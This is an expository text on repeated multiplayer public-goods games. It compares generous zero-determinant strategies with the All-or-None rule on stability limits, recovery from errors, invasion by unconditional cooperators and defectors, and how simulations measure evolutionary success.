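Every generous entry is exactly 0.20 higher than the matching entry of the extortioner with the same slope, because raising the baseline from 0 to rc − c adds φ(1−s)(rc − c) to each entry. One entry is lower than pTFT's. After being the only player to defect, a generous player cooperates in the next round with probability 0.90, whereas a pTFT player always cooperates.

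If one of four generous players defects by mistake, the other three each cooperate in the next round with probability 0.77, and the player who defected cooperates with probability 0.90. All four therefore cooperate with probability 0.77³ × 0.90, or about 0.41, compared with 0.30 for four pTFT players.

The difference over many rounds is much larger. Adding up the formulas for all n players shows that the expected number of defectors is multiplied each round by 1 − (1−s)(r−1), which is 0.8 here. One slip therefore leads to an average of five defections, including the slip itself. For pTFT the factor is 1, so the expected number of defectors stays the same, while the actual number varies at random until everyone cooperates or everyone defects. If players err in 1 per cent of their moves, the generous group cooperates about 95 per cent of the time and the pTFT group half the time.

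Chen, Wu and Wang (2021), in *Evolutionary dynamics of zero-determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer games*, observe that errors do more damage when φ is small. This is because a smaller φ slows the recovery. Halving φ in the example raises the factor from 0.8 to 0.9, which doubles the number of defections per slip and lowers the cooperation rate to about 92 per cent.

### How much generosity a group can afford

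A generous strategy resists a lone deviator only if deviating doesn't pay. Let n − 1 members of a group use the same generous strategy while the last member does something else. Write L for the loss of each generous player and M for the deviator's. From the point of view of one generous player, the co-players are n − 2 others who each lose L and a deviator who loses M, so the enforced equation is

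((n−2)L + M)/(n−1) = sL, which gives M = [1 − (n−1)(1−s)] × L.

L cannot be negative, because no group can average more than full cooperation pays. If the bracket is positive, anything that hurts the generous players also hurts the deviator. If it is negative, the deviator gains by hurting them, and this happens when

n > (2−s)/(1−s), or equivalently s < 1 − 1/(n−1).

Hilbe and colleagues derive this limit for a single defector in their evolutionary study. The proof in the paper on alliances covers every deviation, in any social dilemma where full cooperation is the best outcome for the group and full defection the worst. When s equals the limit, the deviator earns rc − c whatever they do, so the strategy is still a Nash equilibrium but doesn't discourage deviation.

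At s = 0.8 the limit is n = 6. The following payoffs are for a permanent defector among generous players, with r = 2 and c = 1. Each player would earn 1 from full cooperation.

| Group size n | Defector's payoff | Each generous player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 1.11 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 1.33 | 0.59 |

Defection is advantageous in larger groups because each generous player enforces a loss on the average payoff of its co-players, and that average includes the other generous players. In a large group, nearly all the co-players are generous, and their own losses account for most of the enforced loss, so little is left for the defector. The generous players respond to the defector by cooperating in only 46 per cent of rounds in the group of four, but they still cooperate in 68 per cent in the group of eight.

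The limit does not depend on the multiplication factor r. A more productive public good changes how much a deviator gains or loses and speeds up recovery from mistakes, but it can't make an unstable generous strategy stable. The stability of All-or-None, however, does depend on r.

The limit also implies that stable strategies in large groups recover slowly from errors. Stability requires 1 − s to be at most 1/(n−1), so with φ = 1/c each error leads to at least (n−1)/(r−1) defections on average. With r = 2 and an error rate of 1 per cent, a generous strategy at the limit sustains cooperation in about 97 per cent of moves in a group of four, 86 per cent in a group of twenty and 67 per cent in a group of a hundred. Raising φ helps very little, because φ can barely exceed 1/c when the slope is close to 1. In large groups, stable generous players therefore behave much like pTFT players and are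 similarly vulnerable to errors.

### The same limit from gradual change

Chen and colleagues reached a threshold that looks different. They used adaptive dynamics, a method that starts with a population in which everyone has the same strategy and moves it in whatever direction a small change would raise a single deviator's payoff. They also write the enforced equation differently, as

π(own) − l = w × Σ(π(j) − l),

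with the sum running over the n−1 co-players. The sum is n−1 times the co-players' average surplus over the baseline, so s = 1/((n−1)w). A large weight w corresponds to a small slope, and pTFT has w = 1/(n−1).

Chen and colleagues find that the baseline changes at the rate (1 − (n−2)w)/(1 + w). It rises if w is below 1/(n−2), and substituting the expression for s turns this condition into s > 1 − 1/(n−1). The two thresholds are the same:

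| Group size n | Smallest stable slope s | Largest stable weight w |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | no limit |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.125 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.0102 |

The agreement arises because a deviator who raises their own baseline slightly also raises the residents' payoff, and the sign of the bracket in the equation for M determines whether the deviator shares in that gain.

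Under adaptive dynamics, the baseline rises from any starting value to rc − c when the slope s is above the limit set by the stability condition. When the slope is below the limit, the baseline falls to zero and extortion takes over, even in a population that began close to full cooperation. Selection on small changes does not affect the slope, because players who share a baseline all earn that baseline whatever their slopes. Selection therefore does not keep a generous population above the limit, and random drift in s can move the population below it.

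### Replacing a whole population

For two players the limit on s is 0, so every generous ZD strategy satisfies it. If a co-player's deviation lowers a generous player's payoff, the co-player also loses a share s of that amount. Akin calls a strategy "good" if it sustains full cooperation as a Nash equilibrium. Stewart and Plotkin show that the generous ZD strategies are exactly the ZD strategies that are good.

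Yet Stewart and Plotkin's own condition for evolutionary robustness is stricter. In a population of N players under weak selection, a generous ZD strategy is robust against all other strategies if and only if

s ≥ (N+1)/(2N−1).

The bound is 0.58 for a population of 10 and 0.51 for one of 100, and it tends to 1/2 as N grows. In a population of two it equals 1, so no generous strategy is robust. Chen and colleagues quote this result as an upper bound of (2N+1)/(N+1) on w, but the numerator should be 2N − 1.

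The difference comes from the later stages of a takeover, which the Nash condition does not cover. Suppose that, in a population of 100 with s = 0.3, mutants cooperate fully with one another but make residents they meet lose 1 per round, and therefore lose 0.3 per round themselves. While the mutants are few, they nearly always meet residents and lose about 0.3 on average. Residents seldom meet a mutant and lose almost nothing, so selection works against the mutants. As the mutants spread, they meet one another more often and lose less, while the residents meet them more often and lose more. Once mutants make up more than 23 per cent of the population, they do better than the residents.

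This tipping point is roughly s/(1+s) in a large population. Under weak selection, a mutant's chance of taking over exceeds the neutral value if the tipping point is below one third. The expression s/(1+s) reaches one third at s = 1/2, which is Stewart and Plotkin's bound.

The assumption of weak selection matters a good deal. At β = 0.01, the mutants in the example take over with a probability slightly above the neutral 1 per cent. At β = 1, their early disadvantage hinders them much more, and the probability drops to about 0.16 per cent. A generous strategy with a slope below 1/2 can therefore resist replacement quite well when selection is strong.

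The bound holds against mutants with any length of memory, because a long memory can't help a mutant against a memory-one resident, and no pair of mutants can average more than b − c each, however well they coordinate. Stewart and Plotkin also prove a converse: in populations of more than two, some robust generous strategy can replace any ZD strategy with a baseline below b − c at a rate above the neutral one. So among two-player ZD strategies, robustness requires full cooperation as the baseline.

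### Generous Tit-for-Tat at the edge

In the donation game, generous Tit-for-Tat is the strategy with slope zero and baseline b − c, so its co-player always earns b − c. (The introduction to Hilbe and colleagues' evolutionary study prints this payoff as b.) With b = 3 and c = 1, a permanent defector earns 2 against it, as much as a cooperator, but would earn only 0.32 against a generous strategy with slope 0.8.

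Generous Tit-for-Tat is a Nash equilibrium because players can't gain by deviating against it, but they don't lose by deviating either. Only the generous player loses, so mutants who cooperate with one another can exploit residents without lowering their own payoffs, and the strategy isn't robust. Tit-for-Tat, at the other extreme (s = 1), is also outside Stewart and Plotkin's robust set.

In his published exchange with Dyson, William Press describes how two players who both understand ZD strategies could use this kind of control to make a treaty. Each player fixes the other's payoff at the full cooperative value. If one player's payoff drops, that player may lower the other's by the same amount for the same length of time. Neither can gain by breaking the treaty, and there is time to negotiate before retaliating. But the deterrent is the threat that the other player will change strategy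 later, and a mutant in a fixed population of generous Tit-for-Tat players faces no such threat.

In larger groups, when the residents' slope is 1 − 1/(n−1), a deviator's payoff no longer depends on what they do. The n − 1 residents jointly fix it at rc − c, as a single generous Tit-for-Tat player does in a pair.

### Unconditional cooperators drift in

Hilbe and colleagues point out that neutral drift to ALLC can happen in groups of any size, and even a generous strategy well above the stability limit cannot prevent it. Defectors can profit long before ALLC has taken over. In the group of four with r = 2 and s = 0.8, a defector among three generous players earns 0.69. If one of the three is an unconditional cooperator, the defector earns 1.15, which is more than it would earn under full cooperation. When a large population forms its groups at random, a rare defector does better than the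 rest once about 26 per cent of the others play ALLC. In a population of 100, the descendants of a neutral mutant reach 26 per cent with a probability of about 1 in 26, nearly four times the chance of a complete takeover. The rare-mutation limit excludes this route because it assumes that either ALLC or the generous strategy takes over before a defector appears.

Errors allow unconditional cooperators (ALLC) to invade stable generous strategies. With an error rate of 1 per cent, members of an all-generous group of four earn 0.954 each. A lone ALLC player among three generous players earns 0.964, since unconditional cooperation helps the group recover from errors. A slope above the stability limit ties a deviator's payoff to the residents' payoff, which deters defectors but also gives a share of the gain to anyone who raises the residents' payoff. ALLC therefore spreads when it is rare, but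 does worse than the generous strategy once it is common. In a large population, the two balance when ALLC makes up about 36 per cent, which is enough for defectors to invade. The payoff differences are around 0.01, so in small populations chance would often outweigh them.

### Alliances as a remedy for large groups

The range of stable generous strategies shrinks as groups grow, so Hilbe and colleagues suggest that large groups need further support for cooperation, such as extra incentives between pairs of members, central institutions or alliances of players who share a ZD strategy. An alliance of k players has an effective slope of (s(n−1) − (k−1))/(n−k). If the allies are generous and this slope is positive, the outsiders do best as a group by cooperating fully. When k = n − 1, the slope equals 1 − (n−1)(1−s), the same bracketed term that determines whether a lone deviator gains, so the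 stability limit can be read as a condition on an alliance of all but one player.

Recruiting more allies does not strengthen the deterrent if they all keep the same slope. In a group of eight at s = 0.8, the effective slope falls from 0.8 for one player to 0.65 for four allies, 0.3 for six and −0.4 for seven, because each new ally is another generous player whose losses count towards the other allies' equations. Allies therefore have to become stricter as their number grows. If seven of them raise their slope to 0.93, the effective slope becomes 0.5, and a player who always defects earns 0.64 instead of 1.20 (with r = 2 and c = 1).

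Larger alliances can be more generous than any single player could be. Once they make up a share (r−1)/r of the group, they can guarantee the outsiders the full cooperative payoff on average. With r = 2, four unconditional cooperators in a group of eight do this, because their contributions give every player 1. This extra generosity makes the outsiders better off but gives them no reason to contribute.

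Hilbe and colleagues go further and say that generosity becomes self-enforcing once a generous alliance reaches a critical mass, because an outsider's best choice is then to be generous too, whatever the remaining outsiders do. Their proof covers a single outsider. With two, the claim can fail even when the effective slope is positive. For example, if six allies in the group of eight use s = 0.8, the effective slope is 0.3. If one outsider always cooperates, the other earns 1 by cooperating and 1.39 by defecting. Defecting lowers the outsiders' average to 0.89, but the unconditional cooperator bears the whole loss and earns 0.39. An alliance can thus make cooperation the outsiders' best joint policy while each of them still has a reason to defect.

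Allies can enforce a linear relation between the two average payoffs only if they all use the same slope. Their baselines may differ, and the alliance's baseline is then their average. No baseline can exceed rc − c, so an alliance is generous only if every member is. A member who leaves becomes an outsider and can exploit the rest under the conditions already described. Hilbe and colleagues leave open how alliances form and whether their members would stay. In the evolutionary study, they note that alliances, like the other remedies for large groups, are costly and need an evolutionary explanation of their own.

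## The All-or-None rule, its recovery from errors and its stability

A generous player lowers their cooperation a little for each co-player who defects. All-or-None (AoN) makes no such gradations. It cooperates after a round in which all group members, oneself included, took the same action, and defects after any other round:

p(C,n−1) = p(D,0) = 1, and all other entries are 0.

For a group of four, All-or-None is (1, 0, 0, 0; 0, 0, 0, 1). The first 1 keeps a cooperating group cooperating. The last 1 makes the players all cooperate again after a round in which everyone defected. Without it, the strategy would be Grim, which never cooperates again after a round without full cooperation, except by mistake.

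An AoN player needs to know only how many of the n players cooperated. All AoN players in a group see the same number, so apart from errors, they always choose the same action next. Most of AoN's strengths and weaknesses follow from this coordination. Two Tit-for-Tat players, by contrast, each respond to the other's move, so they start choosing different actions after one of them makes an error.

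### From Pavlov to All-or-None

The two-player version long predates the name. In *Evolution of Learning among Pavlov Strategies in a Competitive Environment with Noise*, Kraines and Kraines (1995) use "Pavlov" for a family of strategies that learn from rewards and punishments at different speeds. In a population of these strategies, mutants who learn more slowly than the rest cannot invade, and neither can mutants who learn much faster, because they overreact. The member that learns immediately is Win-Stay Lose-Shift (WSLS), which repeats an action that paid well and changes one that did not. In the donation game, the payoffs b and b − c count as wins and the payoffs 0 and −c as losses, so WSLS is (1, 0; 0, 1), which is All-or-None for n = 2.

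Nowak and Sigmund (1993) established WSLS as a serious rival to Tit-for-Tat in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*. They simulated mixed populations of probabilistic strategies under mutation and selection, and the success of WSLS surprised them. They attributed this success to two advantages over Tit-for-Tat: WSLS corrects occasional mistakes, and it exploits unconditional cooperators, who would otherwise spread and allow defectors to invade.

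Hauert and Schuster (1997), in *Effects of increasing the number of players and memory size*, extended the simulations to larger groups and kept the name Pavlov. Pinheiro and colleagues introduced the name "All-or-None" after the rule prevailed in their simulations. Hilbe and colleagues call the same rule WSLS at every group size.

"Win-stay, lose-shift" is a slightly misleading name for AoN in larger groups. With four players, r = 2 and c = 1, a cooperator with two cooperating co-players earns 0.5, and so does a defector with one cooperating co-player. AoN makes the cooperator switch and the defector stay, so no payoff threshold can separate wins from losses. Such a threshold exists only if the multiplication factor r is below n/(n−2). The condition derived below implies that, in groups of five or more, an r that low is also too low for AoN to be stable.

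AoN fails the membership test for ZD strategies even in pairs, and the payoffs show why it cannot enforce a linear relation. With b = 3, c = 1 and very rare errors, a WSLS player has these long-run results:

| Co-player | WSLS player's payoff | Co-player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| ALLD | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| WSLS | 2 | 2 |
| ALLC | 2.5 | 0.5 |

A ZD strategy would put the three pairs of payoffs on a straight line. Here the co-player's payoff rises and then falls as the WSLS player's payoff rises. A generous player never earns more than the co-players' average, and an extortionate player never earns less. A WSLS player can earn more or less than that average, depending on the co-players' strategies. If AoN deters defection, it must do so by making defection unprofitable, without guaranteeing anything about relative payoffs.

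### Recovery from a mistake

Suppose that four AoN players are cooperating and one of them defects by mistake in round 2:

| Round | Actions | Payoff of the player who slipped | Payoff of each other player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All cooperate | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | One defects by mistake | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | All defect | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | All cooperate | 1 | 1 |

After round 2, each of the three cooperators has two cooperating co-players, and the player who slipped has three. Since p(C,2) and p(D,3) are both 0, all four defect in round 3. Since p(D,0) = 1, all four then cooperate in round 4.

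The player who slipped has to defect with the others in round 3. If that player cooperated to make amends, round 3 would also be mixed and the others would defect again in round 4. The slip lowers that player's total payoff over the two rounds by 0.5 and each other player's by 1.5.

In a group of n, one slip leads to n + 1 defections, counting the slip itself and the following round, in which everyone defects. That makes five in the group of four, the same as the average for a generous group with slope 0.8. The generous group takes a random number of rounds to recover, whereas the AoN group returns to full cooperation two rounds after the slip unless somebody errs again.

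However, if a player accidentally cooperates in round 3, the round is mixed and everyone defects once more. Whatever the group intended in one round, it intends to cooperate in the next if nobody erred and to defect if anyone did, except when everyone errs at once, which is rare enough to ignore here. The group therefore intends to cooperate in a share (1−ε)^n of all rounds. With an error rate of 1 per cent, the actual rates of cooperation are as follows. The last column gives the rates for a generous strategy at its stability limit, with r = 2 and φ = 1/c.

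| Group size n | All-or-None | Generous, at the stability limit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95% | 97% |
| 10 | 90% | 92% |
| 20 | 81% | 86% |
| 100 | 37% | 67% |

When errors are isolated, each produces about the same number of defections under the two strategies, with n + 1 under AoN and an average of n − 1 under the generous strategy when r = 2. But in a group of a hundred, somebody errs in 63 per cent of rounds. After each of those rounds, the whole AoN group defects in the next, while a generous group makes only a small adjustment for each error. AoN's quick recovery is therefore an advantage mainly in small groups or where mistakes are very rare.

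Pinheiro and colleagues find that selection favours a looser version of the rule when errors are common. In their groups of five, once players err in more than about 10 per cent of their moves, the prevailing strategies cooperate after nearly unanimous rounds as well as unanimous ones.

Recovery also depends on the players moving at the same time. If two WSLS players take turns, each cooperates only if the last two moves, one by each player, were the same. A single mistaken defection then starts the sequence D, D, C, D, D, C, which continues until another mistake produces two cooperative moves in a row. In the simulated games of *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, two WSLS players earn 106.5 each, compared with 190 for two unconditional cooperators.

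No other memory-one strategy fully replaces WSLS in the alternating game. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* shows that when players make errors, every stable cooperative memory-one strategy must randomise after mutual defection. These strategies are Nash equilibria, but none is evolutionarily stable. WSLS, by contrast, is evolutionarily stable in the simultaneous game if the benefit is large enough relative to the cost and errors are rare.

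### When defection does not pay

A permanent defector among n − 1 AoN players meets full cooperation from them every other round. They cooperate after a round in which everyone defected, see a mixed outcome, defect, and then cooperate again. The defector earns rc(n−1)/n in one round and nothing in the next, or rc(n−1)/(2n) on average. Residents who meet only one another earn rc − c. Defection therefore does not pay if

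rc − c ≥ rc(n−1)/(2n), which gives r ≥ 2n/(n+1).

Hilbe and colleagues quote this as the condition for the strategy to be a Nash equilibrium, which requires that no other deviation pays either. This is easy to check, because the n − 1 residents always act together. A deviator faces only two situations:

- If the residents are about to cooperate, cooperating earns rc − c and keeps them cooperating. Defecting earns rc(n−1)/n and makes them defect next.
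- If the residents are about to defect, defecting earns 0 and brings them back to cooperation. Cooperating earns rc/n − c, which is negative, and makes them defect again.

The deviator can cooperate forever, alternate between exploiting the residents and waiting for them to cooperate again, or keep cooperating with defectors at a loss. Any longer pattern is a mixture of these three, so its average payoff cannot exceed that of the best one. A deviator who remembers the whole game therefore does no better than one who remembers a single round.

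The same condition follows from comparing what a player saves and loses by cheating once. The cheater saves the net cost of contributing, c(1 − r/n), but loses one round of full cooperation, worth rc − c. As the group grows, the saving rises towards c because the cheater's share of the return on their own contribution shrinks, while the loss stays the same. In very large groups, rc − c must therefore be at least c, so r must be at least 2. Any r of 2 or more meets the condition at every group size. With r = 1.9, AoN is stable in groups of up to 19, and with r = 1.5 only in groups of two or three.

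For two players, the limit is r = 4/3, which corresponds to a benefit of at least twice the cost (b ≥ 2c) in the donation game. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* gives the same condition and compares WSLS with the other 15 deterministic memory-one strategies. Of these, only ALLC and (1, 1; 1, 0), which defects only after mutual defection, also reach full cooperation with themselves when errors are rare. Both are unstable at any benefit. Against (1, 1; 1, 0), for instance, a co-player can earn nearly b per round by defecting except when an error has led to mutual defection, after which it cooperates once.

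The stability condition for generous strategies limited the slope s, not r. The table shows both strategies against a player who always defects, with r = 2 and c = 1, so full cooperation gives a payoff of 1.

| Group size n | Smallest r at which AoN is stable | Defector's payoff among AoN players | Defector's payoff among generous players, s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.60 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
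| 6 | 1.71 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 1.78 | 0.88 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 0.90 | 1.33 |

The generous strategy deters defection slightly better than AoN in the group of four. AoN deters it better in groups of five or more because its players withdraw all their contributions every other round, regardless of group size. A generous strategy could match AoN's deterrence in these larger groups only by raising its slope.

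Shorter games require a higher r, because the round of punishment may never come. If the game continues after each round with probability δ, a cheater weighs the saving against δ(rc − c), and the condition becomes

r ≥ (1+δ)n/(1+δn).

Pinheiro and colleagues use games that last 25 rounds on average in most of their calculations, so δ is 0.96. In a group of five, this raises the limit only from 1.67 to 1.69, while an average of two rounds would raise it to 2.14. The opening move has little effect in long games. If all the players in an AoN group open with defection, the first round is unanimous, so they cooperate from the second round on.

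### Why unconditional cooperators cannot drift in

Unconditional cooperation helps a generous population recover from errors, so ALLC can spread there, but it hinders recovery in an AoN population.

In a two-player game, a WSLS player who defects by mistake against an ALLC player keeps defecting, because the ALLC player still cooperates and each defection counts as a win. The exploitation ends only when one of them makes another error. If errors are rare, the pair spends half its time in mutual cooperation and half in one-sided defection. The WSLS player earns b − c/2 and the ALLC player b/2 − c, which are the payoffs of 2.5 and 0.5 in the earlier table. Two WSLS players earn 2 each, so the WSLS player profits from exploiting the ALLC player.

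In larger groups, an unconditional cooperator (ALLC) prevents the unanimous defection that AoN players need to resume cooperation. In a group of one ALLC player and three AoN players, an error by any player ends cooperation, and the AoN players then defect until the ALLC player defects by mistake. Since four players can end cooperation but only one can restore it, the AoN players exploit the ALLC player four fifths of the time. With two players of each type, restoring cooperation takes two simultaneous errors, so the group spends almost all its time in exploitation.

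The next table compares what a player would earn from each strategy with the same three co-players, who all play AoN or ALLC. It assumes r = 2, c = 1, rare errors and a very long game.

| ALLC players among the three co-players | Payoff from AoN | Payoff from ALLC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

AoN earns more than ALLC in every row, so selection works against ALLC whether it is rare or common. A rare ALLC mutant earns −0.2 in a population where most residents earn 1, and has practically no chance of taking over. AoN therefore blocks the usual way defectors undermine cooperative populations, which is to invade after ALLC has spread.

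However, the exploitation is less profitable than in pairs. AoN players who share a group with a single ALLC player earn 0.6 each, less than they would get from full cooperation, because they exploit one person's contribution but lose the benefit of their own. ALLC still cannot invade because the ALLC player loses much more.

The protection also depends on errors. Without them, AoN and ALLC players behave identically in a cooperating group, so ALLC can drift in. In short games, much of the play may be over before the first error. At an error rate of 1 per cent, a group of four makes an error about once every 25 rounds, so in a game of that length the payoff differences would be well below those in the table. At the 5 per cent rate that Pinheiro and colleagues use in their main calculations, errors occur about every five rounds.

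Pinheiro and colleagues also tested AoN against players who cooperate at random half the time. AoN does better than these players at any frequency, and they drive ALLC to extinction. With three random co-players, an AoN player sees a unanimous round only one time in eight and defects the rest of the time, so it acts much like ALLD.

### Getting started among defectors

A single AoN player among defectors cooperates every other round, because it cooperates after a round in which everyone defected and defects after the mixed outcome that follows. Its average payoff is (rc/n − c)/2, which is −0.25 in the group of four with r = 2 and −0.4 in a group of ten. Defectors among themselves earn 0. An AoN mutant therefore starts at a disadvantage in a population of defectors, whereas an extortionate or pTFT mutant also earns 0 and can enter by neutral drift.

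Adding AoN players to a group helps little until every member plays AoN. A group of four with either one or three defectors alternates between full defection and a round in which only the AoN players cooperate. In every mixed group, each AoN player therefore earns c/2 less than each defector.

We can now work out how common AoN must be to spread. Let x be its share of a large population. Compared with defecting, playing AoN means contributing in half the rounds, at an average net cost of c(1 − r/n)/2. If all the co-players also use AoN, which happens with probability x^(n−1), the group cooperates in every round instead of every other round, and this adds (rc − c)/2. The two strategies earn the same when

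x^(n−1) = (1 − r/n)/(r − 1).

AoN spreads above this critical share, and ALLD spreads below it. Games with such a tipping point are called coordination games. Pinheiro and colleagues found this pattern numerically in groups of five. The critical share fell as r rose, and it hardly depended on the other parameters when games were long. For five players, the equation gives critical shares of 88 per cent at r = 2, 67 per cent at r = 3 and 51 per cent at r = 4.

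At a fixed r, larger groups push the critical share up very quickly, because groups made up entirely of AoN players become rare:

| Group size n, with r = 2 | Critical share of AoN |
|---|---|
| 3 | 58% |
| 4 | 79% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 98% |
| 20 | 99.4% |

AoN is a Nash equilibrium in all these cases, but in the larger groups a few defectors can reverse the direction of selection. In a population of 100 with β = 1, c = 1 and negligible errors, the fixation formula gives a single ALLD mutant a probability of about 0.5 per cent of taking over an AoN population when groups have four members and r = 2. This is half the neutral value. In groups of ten with the same r, the probability is about 10 per cent, ten times the neutral value, because the first defector earns only slightly less than the residents and defectors earn more than residents once there are three of them. Raising r to 4 in the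 groups of ten reduces the probability to about one in 8,000.

For pairs, the equation gives a critical share of c/(b − c), which is one half if b = 3c. Under weak selection in a large population, this share must be below one third for an AoN mutant to have an advantage among defectors, so b must exceed 4c. Conversely, selection favours an ALLD mutant taking over a WSLS population if b is below 2.5c. When b is between 2c and 2.5c, defectors therefore replace WSLS more often than they would by chance alone, even though WSLS is a Nash equilibrium.

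## How simulations measure whether evolution favours a strategy

The critical shares and fixation probabilities calculated for All-or-None each apply to a single rival strategy. To test a strategy against a wider range of rivals, researchers draw mutants at random from the whole memory-one space. Each of a mutant's 2n probabilities can be any number between 0 and 1, so the chance of drawing exactly All-or-None is zero. The chance of drawing an exact generous ZD strategy is also zero, even though there are infinitely many of them, because they form a surface with fewer dimensions than the full space. A simulation can therefore only measure how much time a population spends close to these strategies, and the result depends on how "close" is defined.

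### A chain of random residents

Most of these simulations use a process that Lorens Imhof and Martin Nowak devised. Baek and colleagues describe its steps:

1. Start with a population in which everyone uses the same strategy.
2. Draw a mutant by picking each of its probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1.
3. Calculate the payoffs of mutants and residents, and from them the mutant's fixation probability ρ.
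4. With probability ρ, make the mutant the new resident. Otherwise keep the old one.
5. Go back to step 2 with a new mutant.

Time in this process is the number of mutants introduced so far. A resident that outlasts 5,000 mutants counts 5,000 times, and a takeover counts as instantaneous however long it would really take.

Without selection, every mutant takes over with probability 1/N. Residents are then random draws from the strategy space, and each lasts for N mutants on average, so the share of time the population spends in a region equals that region's share of the total volume. Selection favours a region if the population spends more time there than this neutral baseline.

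Adaptive dynamics, by contrast, allows only mutants that are almost identical to the resident. LaPorte and Nowak (2023) point out in *A geometric process of evolutionary game dynamics* that a population near ALLD can't reach cooperation by such small steps, whereas a distant mutant can take it there. They also solved a simplified version of the Imhof–Nowak process exactly for reactive strategies in the donation game. In the basic version, a mutant takes over whenever it earns more against the residents than they earn among themselves, apart from a little noise. The exact solution peaks near ALLD and generous Tit-for-Tat, as do simulations of the original process, so those peaks are not accidents of finite runs. But a reactive strategy has only two probabilities, and there is no comparable solution against which to check simulations of strategies with four or fourteen.

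### Time spent near a set of strategies

The neighbourhood measure comes from *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012). The δ-neighbourhood of a set contains every strategy within Euclidean distance δ of some member of the set. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between two strategies' probabilities. The measure is the share of time the population spends in the neighbourhood, divided by the neighbourhood's share of the volume of the strategy space. It equals 1 under neutrality. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund set δ to 0.1, and Stewart and Plotkin set it to 0.05.

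The size of the set limits how high this ratio can go. In the donation game, the membership test for ZD strategies comes down to

p(CC) + p(DD) = p(CD) + p(DC),

and a strategy's distance from the ZD set is, except at the very edge of the space, half the difference between the two sides. About 26 per cent of all strategies lie within 0.1 of the set, and 13 per cent lie within 0.05. Even if a population never left the neighbourhood, the ratio could not rise above 3.8 in the first case or 7.5 in the second. A neighbourhood of radius 0.05 around WSLS, on the other hand, fills about two millionths of the space, so its ratio could reach half a million. A higher ratio for a point than for a set may therefore say little about which of them the population visits more.

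Selection can also favour a small part of a set that it disfavours as a whole. Stewart and Plotkin report this for ZD strategies, which selection disfavours overall even though populations spend over a hundred times longer near the robust generous ones than expected by chance. With b = 3, c = 1 and N = 100, the neighbourhood of the robust generous strategies fills only about 0.11 per cent of the space. Spending a hundred times longer there than expected would take up about 11 per cent of the time, which is still less than the 13 per cent expected by chance for the neighbourhood of all ZD strategies.

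The ratio for ZD strategies also depends on how well their rivals do. For WSLS, the two sides of the equation are 2 and 0, which puts it at a distance of 1 from the ZD set, the maximum possible. Hilbe and colleagues attribute the low ratio for ZD strategies in larger populations partly to the time those populations spend close to WSLS, and so away from ZD strategies.

### The nearest one per cent

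A fixed radius doesn't work for games with more than two players, because too few random mutants fall within it. Out of ten million random mutants, about 300 would be expected to fall within 0.1 of WSLS in the two-player game, but fewer than one within 0.1 of All-or-None in the three-player game.

In their evolutionary study of groups, Hilbe and colleagues fix the volume of the neighbourhood around a strategy instead of its radius. They choose a reference strategy and record how often the resident strategy is among the 1 per cent of memory-one strategies closest to it. Selection favours the reference strategy if this happens more than 1 per cent of the time. This baseline is the same for every strategy and group size, and about 100,000 of their ten million mutants fall in each neighbourhood.

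However, the radius now has to grow with the group. All-or-None is at a corner of the space, since all its probabilities are 0 or 1. In four dimensions, only a sixteenth of a ball around a corner lies inside the space, with a volume of π²δ⁴/32. Setting this volume to 0.01 gives a radius δ of 0.42. The table extends the calculation to larger groups, assuming Euclidean distance as in the earlier two-player study. The last column is the radius divided by √(2n), which is the typical gap between All-or-None's probabilities and the matching probabilities of a strategy at the edge of the neighbourhood.

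| Group size n | Probabilities in a strategy | Radius of the nearest 1% | Typical gap per probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 10 | 1.15 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 12 | 1.33 | 0.38 |
| 7 | 14 | 1.50 | 0.40 |

For a strategy drawn at random, the typical gap is 0.58. In a group of seven, a player at the edge of the neighbourhood might cooperate with probability 0.6 after unanimous rounds and 0.4 after all others. Such a player leans only slightly towards All-or-None and would not restore cooperation after a mistake as All-or-None does.

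Some strategies inside the neighbourhood behave differently from All-or-None. Grim differs from it only in the probability p(D,0), so its distance is 1 whatever the group size. It counts as near All-or-None in groups of five or more, although Grim players hardly ever recover from an error. ALLD differs in two probabilities, so its distance is √2, or about 1.41. In a group of seven, the nearest 1 per cent includes ALLD and every strategy that ignores the past and cooperates with a fixed probability of up to about a third.

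The generous strategy with s = 0.8 that Hilbe and colleagues use as a reference point does not have this problem. Most of its probabilities are well away from 0 and 1, so more of the space surrounds it, and a radius of about 0.9 is enough to include 1 per cent of strategies in a group of seven. ALLD is 2.5 away. Populations of defectors can therefore add to All-or-None's count but not to the generous strategy's. It is hard to say by how much, because defectors seldom use most of their probabilities. Those probabilities can drift to almost any value, which would move many defecting residents out of All-or-None's neighbourhood.

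A small distance between strategies can mean a large difference in how often players cooperate, depending on which probability differs. If two WSLS players lower p(CC) from 1 to 0.8, they cooperate in only 69 per cent of their moves. If they instead raise p(CD) from 0 to 0.2, the distance from WSLS is the same, but without errors they keep cooperating in every round. Euclidean distance weights all probabilities equally, including those for situations that almost never occur.

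### A finite list of rules

Pinheiro and colleagues avoid the question of closeness by allowing only deterministic rules. For n players, each rule is a string of n + 2 bits, where 1 means cooperate and 0 means defect. The first bit gives the opening move, and the others give the response to each possible number of contributors in the last round, from 0 to n. There are 128 rules for five players and 4,096 for ten. Because the list is finite, All-or-None itself can arise as a mutant, and Fudenberg and Imhof's matrix gives the exact share of time a population spends at each rule.

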